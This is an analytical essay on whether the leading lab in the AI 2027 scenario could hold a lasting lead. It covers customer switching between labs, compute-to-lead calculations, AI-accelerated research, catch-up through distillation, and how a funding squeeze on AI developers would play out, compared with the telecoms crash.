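Contracts have done little to keep customers. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian describes the terms of large deals with the labs as "not particularly restrictive", after asking businesses that had signed or seen such deals. Customers rarely promise to spend more than they normally would, and when they do, the labs give them discounts. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion, came from metered use rather than flat subscriptions. The labs' own contracts with cloud companies are far stricter.

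Bundling does keep customers, but mainly for companies other than the independent labs. Ramp points out that Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office software and that Microsoft builds Copilot into its own. A firm with 10,000 employees on Workspace already has an AI system without buying one separately. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to offer a system enough better to justify a second bill.

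A leader could also sell its best model only to firms that agree to use no other lab. Suppose using a second-best model hurts a firm equally on every task. If the leader is best at 60 per cent of tasks, a firm that accepts gets a second-best model for 40 per cent of its work and a firm that refuses gets one for 60 per cent, so the firm should accept. If the leader is best at only 40 per cent, the firm should refuse. With an exclusive deal, a lab with a moderate lead could therefore get nearly all of a firm's AI spending once it is best at more than half of the firm's work. Competition authorities would probably object, and rivals could offer discounts to break the deal.

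Even mild restrictions annoy customers. Ramp notes that some turned against Anthropic when it stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use in other companies' software.

### Why leaving is still easy

OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to many AI models, so they can switch models with little new code. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. By then it offered more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, describes a shift from sending every task to the best model towards choosing a model for each task by cost and speed.

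Cloud companies also make it easier to change labs, because Amazon and Microsoft each sell both labs' models. A firm can move work from one lab to the other while keeping the same cloud account and bill and most of its security approvals.

Customers don't always switch providers when they could. Several companies on OpenRouter often host the same freely available model, so a developer can change hosts without changing models. Demirer and his colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gets only about 12 per cent more use. That seems low for identical products, but the estimate measures only how customers respond from one day to the next, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices.

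Differences in quality have also mattered less as cheaper models improved. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some companies now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. The most advanced models' share of the tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent by the time of the September report. The average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 over the same period, and by another 21 per cent in October. Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (September 2026) compares the way sellers were beginning to price tokens with the pricing of salt or wheat.

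That comparison is too strong for the best models. Freely available models cost about 90 per cent less than private ones with similar test scores, but only 6.4 per cent of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's data used the platforms that serve them. Most customers use several providers from a small group of American labs, and pay much more than they would for freely available models.

### How $100 divides

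Suppose a firm spends $100 on AI and sends each task to the lab with the best model for it. Every task costs the same, and two equal rivals share the tasks the leader does not win. If all firms do this, the labs' total revenue divides in the same proportions as the $100.

To see the effect on compute budgets, suppose each lab spends half its revenue on compute, a slightly smaller share than Anthropic spent in the first nine months of 2026. Suppose also that investors fund another $20 of compute spending for each lab for every $100 that customers spend.

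| Leader is best at | Leader's revenue | Each rival's revenue | Revenue ratio | Leader's compute | Each rival's compute | Spending ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of tasks | $40 | $30 | 1.3 | $40 | $35 | 1.1 |
| 60% of tasks | $60 | $20 | 3 | $50 | $30 | 1.7 |
| 90% of tasks | $90 | $5 | 18 | $65 | $22.50 | 2.9 |

If the firm had to choose one lab for everything, the leader would get the whole $100 in all three cases, and a lab best at 40 per cent of tasks could take the market. When customers split their spending among labs, that same lab can afford only about a tenth more compute than each rival. A lab best at 60 per cent of tasks can afford a substantial lead.

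Outside money narrows all these ratios because every lab gets the same amount. Investors would give less to labs that were each best at only 5 per cent of tasks. If the leader got the whole $60, it would spend 42 times as much as either rival in the last row. A gap that large is hard to imagine with Google competing, because Google could still pay for DeepMind's compute out of its advertising income.

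When firms find it too much trouble to route each task to the lab that does it best, the leader gets a larger share of spending. Suppose that half of all spending comes from firms that route and half from firms that send 90 per cent of their work to whichever lab is best at most tasks, as the Azure data might suggest. A leader that is best at 60 per cent of tasks then collects $75 of every $100, six times as much as each of its two rivals.

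Tasks also differ greatly in value. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October 2026, so a lab that was best at coding and nothing else could win most of the business market. Anthropic came from far behind largely through coding. In the third quarter, it earned 63 per cent of its combined revenue with OpenAI, which would put it close to the middle row if OpenAI were its only rival.

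Reaching the last row is much harder. The most advanced models took 69.5 per cent of spending among Ramp's customers in October. If one lab had the only advanced model, and customers kept using AI for the same work, it would get about 70 per cent of their spending. To get 90 per cent, it would also have to win much of the routine work, where several labs have models that are good enough and compete on price. A model as capable as Agent-2 or Agent-3 in AI 2027 might change what counts as routine, since firms would give it work that no current model can do.

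### A few months in front

Dean, writing as romeo, claimed only that OpenBrain could turn its time lead into a significant share of the market, not all of it. Evidence on how quickly customers adopt better models supports him. Developers on OpenRouter took up better models within a few weeks, so a lab with a lead of 3 to 9 months would have nearly all of that time to collect revenue. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 16.7 per cent in December 2025 to 44.8 per cent in October 2026, and its run rate rose ninefold over the same ten months. A lab that was clearly best at coding, the work firms pay most for, could probably reach a 60 per cent share within the period that AI 2027 allows.

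It would be much harder to keep that share after the rivals caught up. Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released its cheap coding model in August 2025. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to repeat this among larger businesses. In October 2026, 6.3 per cent of Ramp's firms were SpaceXAI customers, up by more than half in a month.

Labs also book most of their compute a year or more ahead, so much of the compute bought with revenue from a six-month lead would arrive after the lead had ended. To get the compute sooner, OpenBrain would need investors to fund it in advance, based on a market share that OpenBrain could lose within weeks if customers switched providers.

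## How many months of lead a spending advantage buys

The last premise in the case for OpenBrain is that extra compute produces a lasting lead. AI 2027 puts that lead at 3 to 9 months. Market shares and budgets only show how many times more compute one lab can buy than another, so testing the premise requires converting that ratio into months of lead.

### From a ratio to months

Suppose that two labs' compute grows by the same factor, *g*, every year, and that the leader has *r* times as much as its rival. After *t* years the rival will have *g*^*t* times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when *g*^*t* = *r*, so:

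lead in months = 12 × ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute quadruples every year, a lab with twice its rival's compute is six months ahead, because the rival's compute doubles in six months.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the table uses *g* = 4 for the real labs. For AI 2027, it uses Dean's forecast of 3.4 for the leading lab.

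| Leader and rival | Compute ratio | Yearly growth | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.10 | 4 | 0.8 months |
| OpenAI over Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 months |
| OpenAI over SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 2.8 | 4 | 9 months |
| AI 2027's leader over Google, end of 2027 | 1.25 | 3.4 | 2.2 months |
| AI 2027's leader over Anthropic, end of 2027 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 months |

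On compute alone, OpenAI began 2026 less than a month ahead of DeepMind. By Dean's figures, his leader is two months ahead of Google at the end of 2027, which is below the scenario's range. At his growth rate, a 3-month lead requires about 1.4 times the nearest rival's compute, and a 9-month lead requires 2.5 times.

When compute quadruples annually, each additional six months of lead doubles the compute the leader needs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A lab that wanted to be a year ahead of Anthropic would need four times as much compute, which would cost about $160 billion a year at the same prices.

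Small leads in training compute also make little difference to how capable the models are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. At that rate, 1.10 times as much compute adds 0.6 points and 1.25 times as much adds about 1.5. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

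### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the time a rival needs to match the leader's compute, which is the same as the time to match its models only if both labs get equally good models from the same compute. If Google were 25 per cent more efficient than AI 2027's leader, it would cancel the leader's whole advantage.

Algorithms also improve while the rival is catching up. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If new algorithms spread to every lab at once, compute growth of 3.4 times and algorithmic progress of 3 times multiply the rival's effective compute by about ten each year. Its two-month lag then falls to just over one month, and a lead of 3 to 9 months requires a ratio of about 1.8 to 5.7. If labs instead keep their discoveries secret and each has to find every improvement itself, the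 rival repeats the leader's algorithmic progress with the same delay as its compute, and the original formula holds.

Growth in compute may also slow. Juijn and colleagues expect the world's AI compute to be growing only 1.25 times a year by 2031. At that rate, a lab with 1.25 times its rival's compute would be a full year ahead. The rival would take much longer to close the same gap than when compute was growing faster.

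The blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways of measuring a lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A forward-looking lag is the time a rival will need to reach the level of today's best model, and a backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the rival's current level. The two are equal only if progress is steady. AI 2027 uses the forward-looking definition for its lead, but measurements of real models are nearly always backward-looking.

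### Why a month is worth more in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a modest lead becomes decisive because AI speeds up AI research. The table shows Dean's estimates of the progress multiplier and of the share of the leader's compute that goes to research experiments. The last row converts a two-month lead into months of progress at the old speed. It assumes, as the scenario does, that half of progress comes from compute and that compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

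| | 2024 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier | – | 4 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Share of compute for experiments | 4% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Compute for experiments, H100e | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.9 million | 3.4 million | 5.3 million |
| Worth of a two-month lead | 2 months | 5 months | 11 months | 4 years | 167 years |

In Dean's scenario, the leader uses only 6 per cent of its compute in 2027 to run AI researchers. Using more would produce abundant research labour but leave too little compute for its experiments, so experiments take the larger share and become the bottleneck.

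Faster research makes each month more valuable, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead. A rival that passes through the same stages two months later, with the same compute, gets the same speed-up two months later. The last column of the table is also doubtful, because Dean expects algorithms to be nearing the limits of intelligence by then, and if there is such a limit, the rival will reach it too.

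The lead could lengthen if progress depended mostly on software, because a rival cannot add much compute within a few months. Suppose the leader takes six months to go from an AI that codes better than any person to one that does research better than any person. If research speed is proportional to compute, a rival with 20% less compute would take seven and a half months. It would fall another month and a half behind, or less if its compute grew in the meantime.

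Kokotajlo's claim that AI has strong returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles the output, implies a bigger effect than this. Some evidence supports him. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, improved about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times at small scale. Large labs have therefore gained more from each year of research. But Google and OpenAI both train at the largest scale, so the finding matters much more for a startup's chances against OpenAI than for Google's. Amodei's view that each doubling of training compute brings roughly the same improvement also counts against very strong returns.

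### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens if:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is 6.5, the number of ECI points a lab gains when its effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point makes research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

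Most of the evidence on productivity comes from the labs. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Studies had found no clear gain from using AI when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which would make the loop a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

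However, the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth more than 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If that estimate replaces the threefold figure and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the existing 9 per cent. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

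Other measurements from the labs point to a growing effect:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

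All three are companies' reports about their own products. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and a share of compute that can grow 100-fold must have started below 1 per cent. But the OpenAI figure shows how quickly a lab can move compute into automated research when it finds the results useful.

In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median forecaster 8 per cent. AI 2027 assumes a much larger and earlier speed-up, with overall progress already more than five times as fast by the second quarter of 2027.

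An acceleration could also be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI improves some parts of model training and leaves others unchanged. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once the easy parts are done, the remaining ones limit progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that many observers think AI agents are contributing to frontier research but finding only the easy improvements. If a leader's spurt ended there, its rivals would make the same improvements a few months later.

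A shortage of compute for experiments could have a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace experiment compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If it can, millions of AI researchers would speed up progress even with few spare chips; otherwise, most of them would be waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive. Schwarz and colleagues thought the scenario might underestimate this problem, because some experiments take weeks or months however quickly an AI writes the code.

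### What it costs a rival to catch up

Labs with much less compute provide the best test of how long a compute advantage lasts. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At *g* = 4, the formula gives a lag of 20 months for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute.

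Measured lags are much shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best private models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. In the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 2.2. If the leading Chinese labs really had a tenth of the compute, they got about 4.5 times as much out of each chip as the formula assumes.

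Followers save compute partly by copying ideas, because knowing that something works spares them many failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, from limited public information within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, while a speculative guess for o1 is ten times higher.

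Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 using about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much compute this saves depends on the range of skills tested. A small model distilled from R1 scored 94 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97 per cent, but only 59 per cent on a set of science questions, against R1's 72 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that, across many skills, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

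Anthropic likewise says that Chinese labs have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from tighter rules, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the distillation claim is at least plausible.

Benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are, because a distilled model may do well on the tests its developers had in mind but worse elsewhere. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others copy it. It finds that each generation of open models has taken half as long to catch up as the one before.

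These savings matter less between two large labs, since each can copy the other, but a new idea can still put one of them ahead for a while. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. That is nearly four times the lead that OpenAI's compute gave it over DeepMind at the end of 2025, so among labs of similar size, a good idea can give a lab a longer lead than a larger budget does.

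OpenBrain removes part of the followers' advantage when it stops releasing its best models in January 2027. Rivals can then no longer distil those models, and they may not learn that a new method works. Epoch AI also expects frontier labs to gain more from using their own best models as researchers over the next few years, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

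### Research or customers

Schwarz and colleagues also objected that few commercial labs would put most of their resources into AI for their own use. A lab's lead can depend as much on how it divides its compute as on how much it has. In Dean's figures, the leader uses 83 per cent of its compute for training and internal work and 13 per cent for customers at the end of 2027, compared with 70 and 28 per cent in 2026. Suppose the leader has 1.25 times Google's compute and uses the 2027 split while Google still uses the 2026 one. The leader then has about 1.5 times as much compute for research and training, and its lead grows from two months to almost four. If Google uses the 2027 split and the leader the 2026 one, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the lead to about two weeks.

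The labs' behaviour since 2025 gives the objection mixed support. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent about 60 per cent on research in 2025 and about two-thirds in the first half of 2026. If the 2025 shares are applied to each lab's fleet at the end of that year, OpenAI had about 0.87 million H100e for research and Anthropic about 0.71 million, which reduces OpenAI's lead over Anthropic from 3.5 months to less than 2.

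Anthropic has therefore shown that a commercial lab can put most of its compute into research while its sales grow very fast. But it does that research mainly to build models it can sell, so its figures don't remove Schwarz and colleagues' doubt that a lab would build its best AI for itself and keep it from customers. A lab that withheld its best model for six months would give up revenue just when its compute bill was growing fastest.

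### The most compute and the best model

If having more compute reliably gave a lab a lead, the lab with the most compute would usually have the best model. The table compares the five American labs' compute at the end of 2025 with how they were doing in the following months. Most of the last column comes from Epoch AI's assessment in May 2026.

| Lab | Compute relative to OpenAI | Position in 2026 |
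|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.00 | one of the top two in agentic coding |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | behind the top two in agentic coding |
| Anthropic | 0.68 | one of the top two, with the fastest-growing revenue |
| Meta | 0.57 | spending heavily to catch up |
| SpaceXAI | 0.35 | renting out about half of its compute |

Compute does separate these labs from the rest of the world. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, where the labs with the most compute are. No lab with a tenth of their compute has overtaken them.

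Within the group, compute predicts rank much less reliably. DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI but was behind Anthropic, which had a quarter less than DeepMind. Meta had almost as much as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up. Epoch AI also suspects that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficiently for their size.

The same was true a year earlier. DeepMind probably had slightly more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2024, but OpenAI had released the first reasoning model. Anthropic had little more than half of OpenAI's compute, a lag of five months by the formula, but its Claude 3.7 Sonnet became the most popular model for coding on OpenRouter in early 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on a coding benchmark, so which model was best depended partly on the measure.

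Coding was also where the difference mattered most for revenue. When coding agents took off in late 2025, the formula would have put OpenAI three and a half months ahead of Anthropic. By August 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about 1.6 times OpenAI's, according to You and Bye's figures, up from less than half at the end of 2025.

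## What a funding squeeze would do to the gap between labs

AI 2027's leading lab needs roughly $100 billion of outside money over two years, and nothing in the scenario stops it from raising that much. Real labs raised far more than that in 2026, but investors have abruptly stopped funding new industries in the past. If they stopped funding AI before it paid for itself, each lab would have to cover its spending from its own revenue.

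A funding squeeze could widen or narrow the gap between labs, depending on which of them had relied most on investors. Suppose lab A spends $100 billion a year on compute and lab B spends $60 billion. If investors had supplied $60 billion of A's money and $10 billion of B's, losing that funding would leave A with $40 billion and B with $50 billion. If investors had supplied only $10 billion of A's money but $40 billion of B's, A would be left with $90 billion and B with $20 billion, so A would go from spending 1.7 times as much as B to 4.5 times as much. A could then pull further ahead by buying B's chips cheaply.

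### Who depends on outside money

| Developer | Who pays for its compute | Hard to escape | Can cancel, delay or resell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits from advertising and cloud services | data centre leases, contracts to supply other labs | future chip orders; can rent its chips to cloud customers |
| Meta | Meta's profits from advertising | data centre leases | future chip orders; can use its chips for advertising |
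| Anthropic | customers, plus about $240 billion already raised | at least $276 billion owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | SpaceX's data centres, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| OpenAI | customers and investors | signed contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave | sites that nobody has built yet |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, partly from rent that rival labs pay | debt taken on to buy chips | its chips, by renting them to other labs |

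Google and Meta are the safest, because their advertising businesses would continue without AI investors. Even so, Google also chose to sell new shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this could make Anthropic's lead over its rivals short-lived.

Anthropic has the largest known commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. About $70 billion of that is due by September 2027, and the rest averages about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic's run rate doubled to $162 billion and other costs still took a third, it would have $108 billion a year for compute, slightly less than it would need. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver capacity, so late data centres would also postpone the bills.

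Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that in June 2026 they had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of undelivered services, and that the company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum payments. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that tiny changes in growth compound into very different outcomes. A run rate of $81 billion would reach $145 billion in a year if it grew 5 per cent a month, and $115 billion if it grew 3 per cent.

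OpenAI has no public prospectus, so outsiders cannot tell how much it must pay whatever happens. In *OpenAI*, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) describes the company's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments as staged, and notes that by February they had become about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* reports that OpenAI has already cancelled sites in Britain, Norway and Ohio and dropped a plan to expand its Texas campus from about 1.2 GW to 2 GW. Much of the $1.4 trillion was therefore a plan that OpenAI could abandon.

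SpaceXAI depends on its parent, SpaceX, which depends partly on rent from Anthropic. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion for chips in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to start paying it around $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice to end the deal to cut costs, SpaceX would lose that rent and still owe the debt.

### The telecoms crash

The closest precedent is the American telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002. After Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996, new companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every few months. It was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy from them, much as Broadcom and Google now guarantee Anthropic's leases.

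When lenders pulled back, the heaviest borrowers failed. Winstar and 360networks went bankrupt in 2001, followed by Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom in July. WorldCom, whose managers had also committed accounting fraud, had $107 billion of assets, and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to that time.

Buyers with cash got bargains. A Singaporean state-owned company paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing, which had listed about $22 billion of assets. Level 3, a fibre company with large debts of its own, raised $500 million from Warren Buffett's firm and two others in July 2002, then bought several weaker rivals. But buying early could be a mistake. Cable & Wireless bought most of the data centres of Exodus, a bankrupt web-hosting company, and then put its own American business into bankruptcy. Savvis bought that business for $155 million in 2004.

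No single company took control immediately after the telecom crash. Bankrupt networks kept running, and with smaller debts they could charge less than rivals that had repaid their lenders. WorldCom cut its debt from about $41 billion to about $6 billion and left bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI. SBC and Verizon, regional telephone companies with steady local income, bought AT&T and MCI only in 2005 and 2006. Among AI developers, Google is the most like those regional companies.

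A bankrupt lab's models could also stay on sale, and some of its data centre space might go to Google. If Fluidstack defaulted on its lease at the Lake Mariner site in New York, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease, according to Epoch AI.

The analogy fails because chips lose their value much faster than fibre. Fibre laid in 2000 was still useful in 2010, and better equipment at each end let the same cable carry more traffic. If a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year as the year before, a chip that sits unused for three years has to compete with new chips that do the same work for about 60 per cent less. A lab therefore could not wait four years for a bargain, as Verizon did, and would need cash during the squeeze itself. Buildings and power connections keep their value longer, but they make up only about a quarter of the cost of Anthropic's new capacity.

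Most of the fibre was also unused when the telecoms companies failed. AI chips were scarce in 2026, so others would quickly start using a failed lab's chips unless demand for chips fell too.

### Warnings and credit prices in 2026

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed an "AI-driven market correction" among three main risks to the financial system (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026). The fund gave two possible causes, which were that companies might be able to deliver the same AI capabilities with less investment, or that the economic gains might be smaller than investors expect (NDTV, *IMF Flags AI Risks, Cyber Threats To Global Financial Stability*). Smaller gains would hurt every developer, while cheaper capabilities would do the most harm to the lab that had spent the most and would help its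 followers.

Borrowing could worsen a market fall by forcing investors to sell. Hyperscalers' share of the world's new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of company debt, rose from under 1 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the IMF is also worried about $1.4 trillion of circular AI deals.

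The Bank of England followed on 26 November, putting hyperscalers' financial exposure to AI at more than $4 trillion. It also said some private credit funds were becoming choosier about data centre deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers' AI bonds to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026. But the Bank had seen little damage outside the stock market, where major indices had fallen by 4 to 6 per cent in three months, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Neither institution predicted when a correction would come.

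Credit markets give more detail about who is at risk. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, and its price rises when investors think default is more likely. In October investors were buying this protection against CoreWeave and Oracle, according to DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*. The German report *KI-Schulden* (2026) gives prices for late November as a percentage of the insured debt per year:

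| Borrower | Yearly cost of insurance | Connection to the labs |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 13.1% | supplies OpenAI and Anthropic |
| SoftBank | 5.0% | large investor in OpenAI |
| Oracle | 3.6% | supplies OpenAI |
| Alphabet | 0.9% | owns Google DeepMind |

The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a 68 per cent chance of default, presumably over the swap's five years, though so few people trade these contracts that a handful of deals can move the price. Insuring Oracle's debt had cost less than 0.8 per cent a year earlier. All three companies whose debt is expensive to insure have close ties to OpenAI, so a squeeze on debt would probably reach OpenAI's suppliers before Google's.

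CoreWeave already shows how that could happen. It must repay $4.4 billion by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. In the third quarter it paid interest on its debt at an annual rate of about 7 per cent, but its bonds now yield almost 18 per cent. If it has to borrow at close to that rate to repay old loans, it will have less money to build for either lab.

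Shareholders were far more optimistic. American shares had their best week since 2022 in the same week that these insurance prices reached records. Shortly before, investors had ordered several times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. By late November, raising money had become expensive for the most indebted builders but was still easy for Anthropic.

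People who expect demand to absorb the new capacity can point to the compute shortage. Axios argued in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even at record levels of capital spending, and chip rental prices were rising. On a panel described by The Information, executives from the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda complained of a shortage of capital rather than customers, though all three companies need to raise money.

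The shortage is good evidence that existing chips would be used, but weaker evidence that the much larger capacity due in 2027 and 2028 would be. Many of the biggest buyers of AI are technology companies that depend on venture capital, so a squeeze could reduce demand as well as supply. You and Bye call it natural to assume that the labs' annual revenue growth will slow from threefold to twofold and then to 50 per cent as the labs approach the size of the largest firms, but they treat this as a starting assumption to test against growth in 2026.

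### Twelve months without investors

Suppose nobody will invest in or lend to AI developers or their parent companies during 2027. The following assumptions show how their compute spending would change:

1. The labs cannot use their savings, and their suppliers release them from contracts they cannot afford.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic keep earning at their latest run rates, $50 billion and $81 billion.
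3. Costs other than compute take a third of revenue, as at Anthropic. This also fits OpenAI. Its revenue and operating loss imply costs of $19 billion in the second quarter, and subtracting compute and share-based pay leaves roughly $17 billion a year.
4. For 2026, OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute and Anthropic $29 billion. The other three developers have the same compute relative to OpenAI as at the end of 2025, valued at OpenAI's prices. SpaceXAI rents out half of its compute.
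5. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX keep their own labs' spending at the 2026 level.

The last column adds a fall of a third in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, with their other costs unchanged.

| Compute spending, $ billion | 2026 | Squeeze, steady revenue | Squeeze, revenue down a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 (1st) | 33 (3rd) | 17 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 45 (2nd) | 45 (2nd) | 45 (1st) |
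| Anthropic | 29 (joint 3rd) | 54 (1st) | 27 (3rd) |
| Meta | 29 (joint 3rd) | 29 (4th) | 29 (2nd) |
| SpaceXAI | 9 (5th) | 9 (5th) | 9 (5th) |
| Spending ratio | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In a funding squeeze, OpenAI would lose first place because it planned to spend far more than it earns. If customers kept buying, Anthropic would lead and the gap between first and second would hardly change. If they did not, Google would lead and the gap would widen moderately.

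The figure for DeepMind may be too low. Google owns its chips, so those it bought in 2026 would still be working in 2027, alongside any new ones. It could also give DeepMind chips that cloud customers no longer wanted. If DeepMind's share of Google's compute rose from 46 to 70 per cent, its compute would be worth about $69 billion. With the labs' revenue down by a third, that would be 2.4 times Meta's.

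SpaceX is the hardest to predict. If it had to pay its bills from rental income alone, it might lease out more of SpaceXAI's chips. Anthropic owes about $17 billion more in the year to September 2027 than its steady revenue could cover. It could save that much in under six months by leaving SpaceX's data centres, but that would return a lot of compute to SpaceXAI.

If the labs can spend their savings, a year without new investment hurts them much less. OpenAI received up to $98 billion from investors in 2026. Rolfes reports that OpenAI expected to use up $27 billion of cash that year and $63 billion in 2027. Not counting money it held before March, it would start 2027 with about $71 billion, enough to cover the $63 billion. Adding that $63 billion to the $33 billion from revenue would give it $96 billion for compute, 1.4 times what Anthropic has committed to pay.

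OpenAI would then have about $8 billion left for 2028, when Rolfes expects its cash outflow, including capital spending, to reach about $110 billion. Anthropic would still have more than $220 billion.
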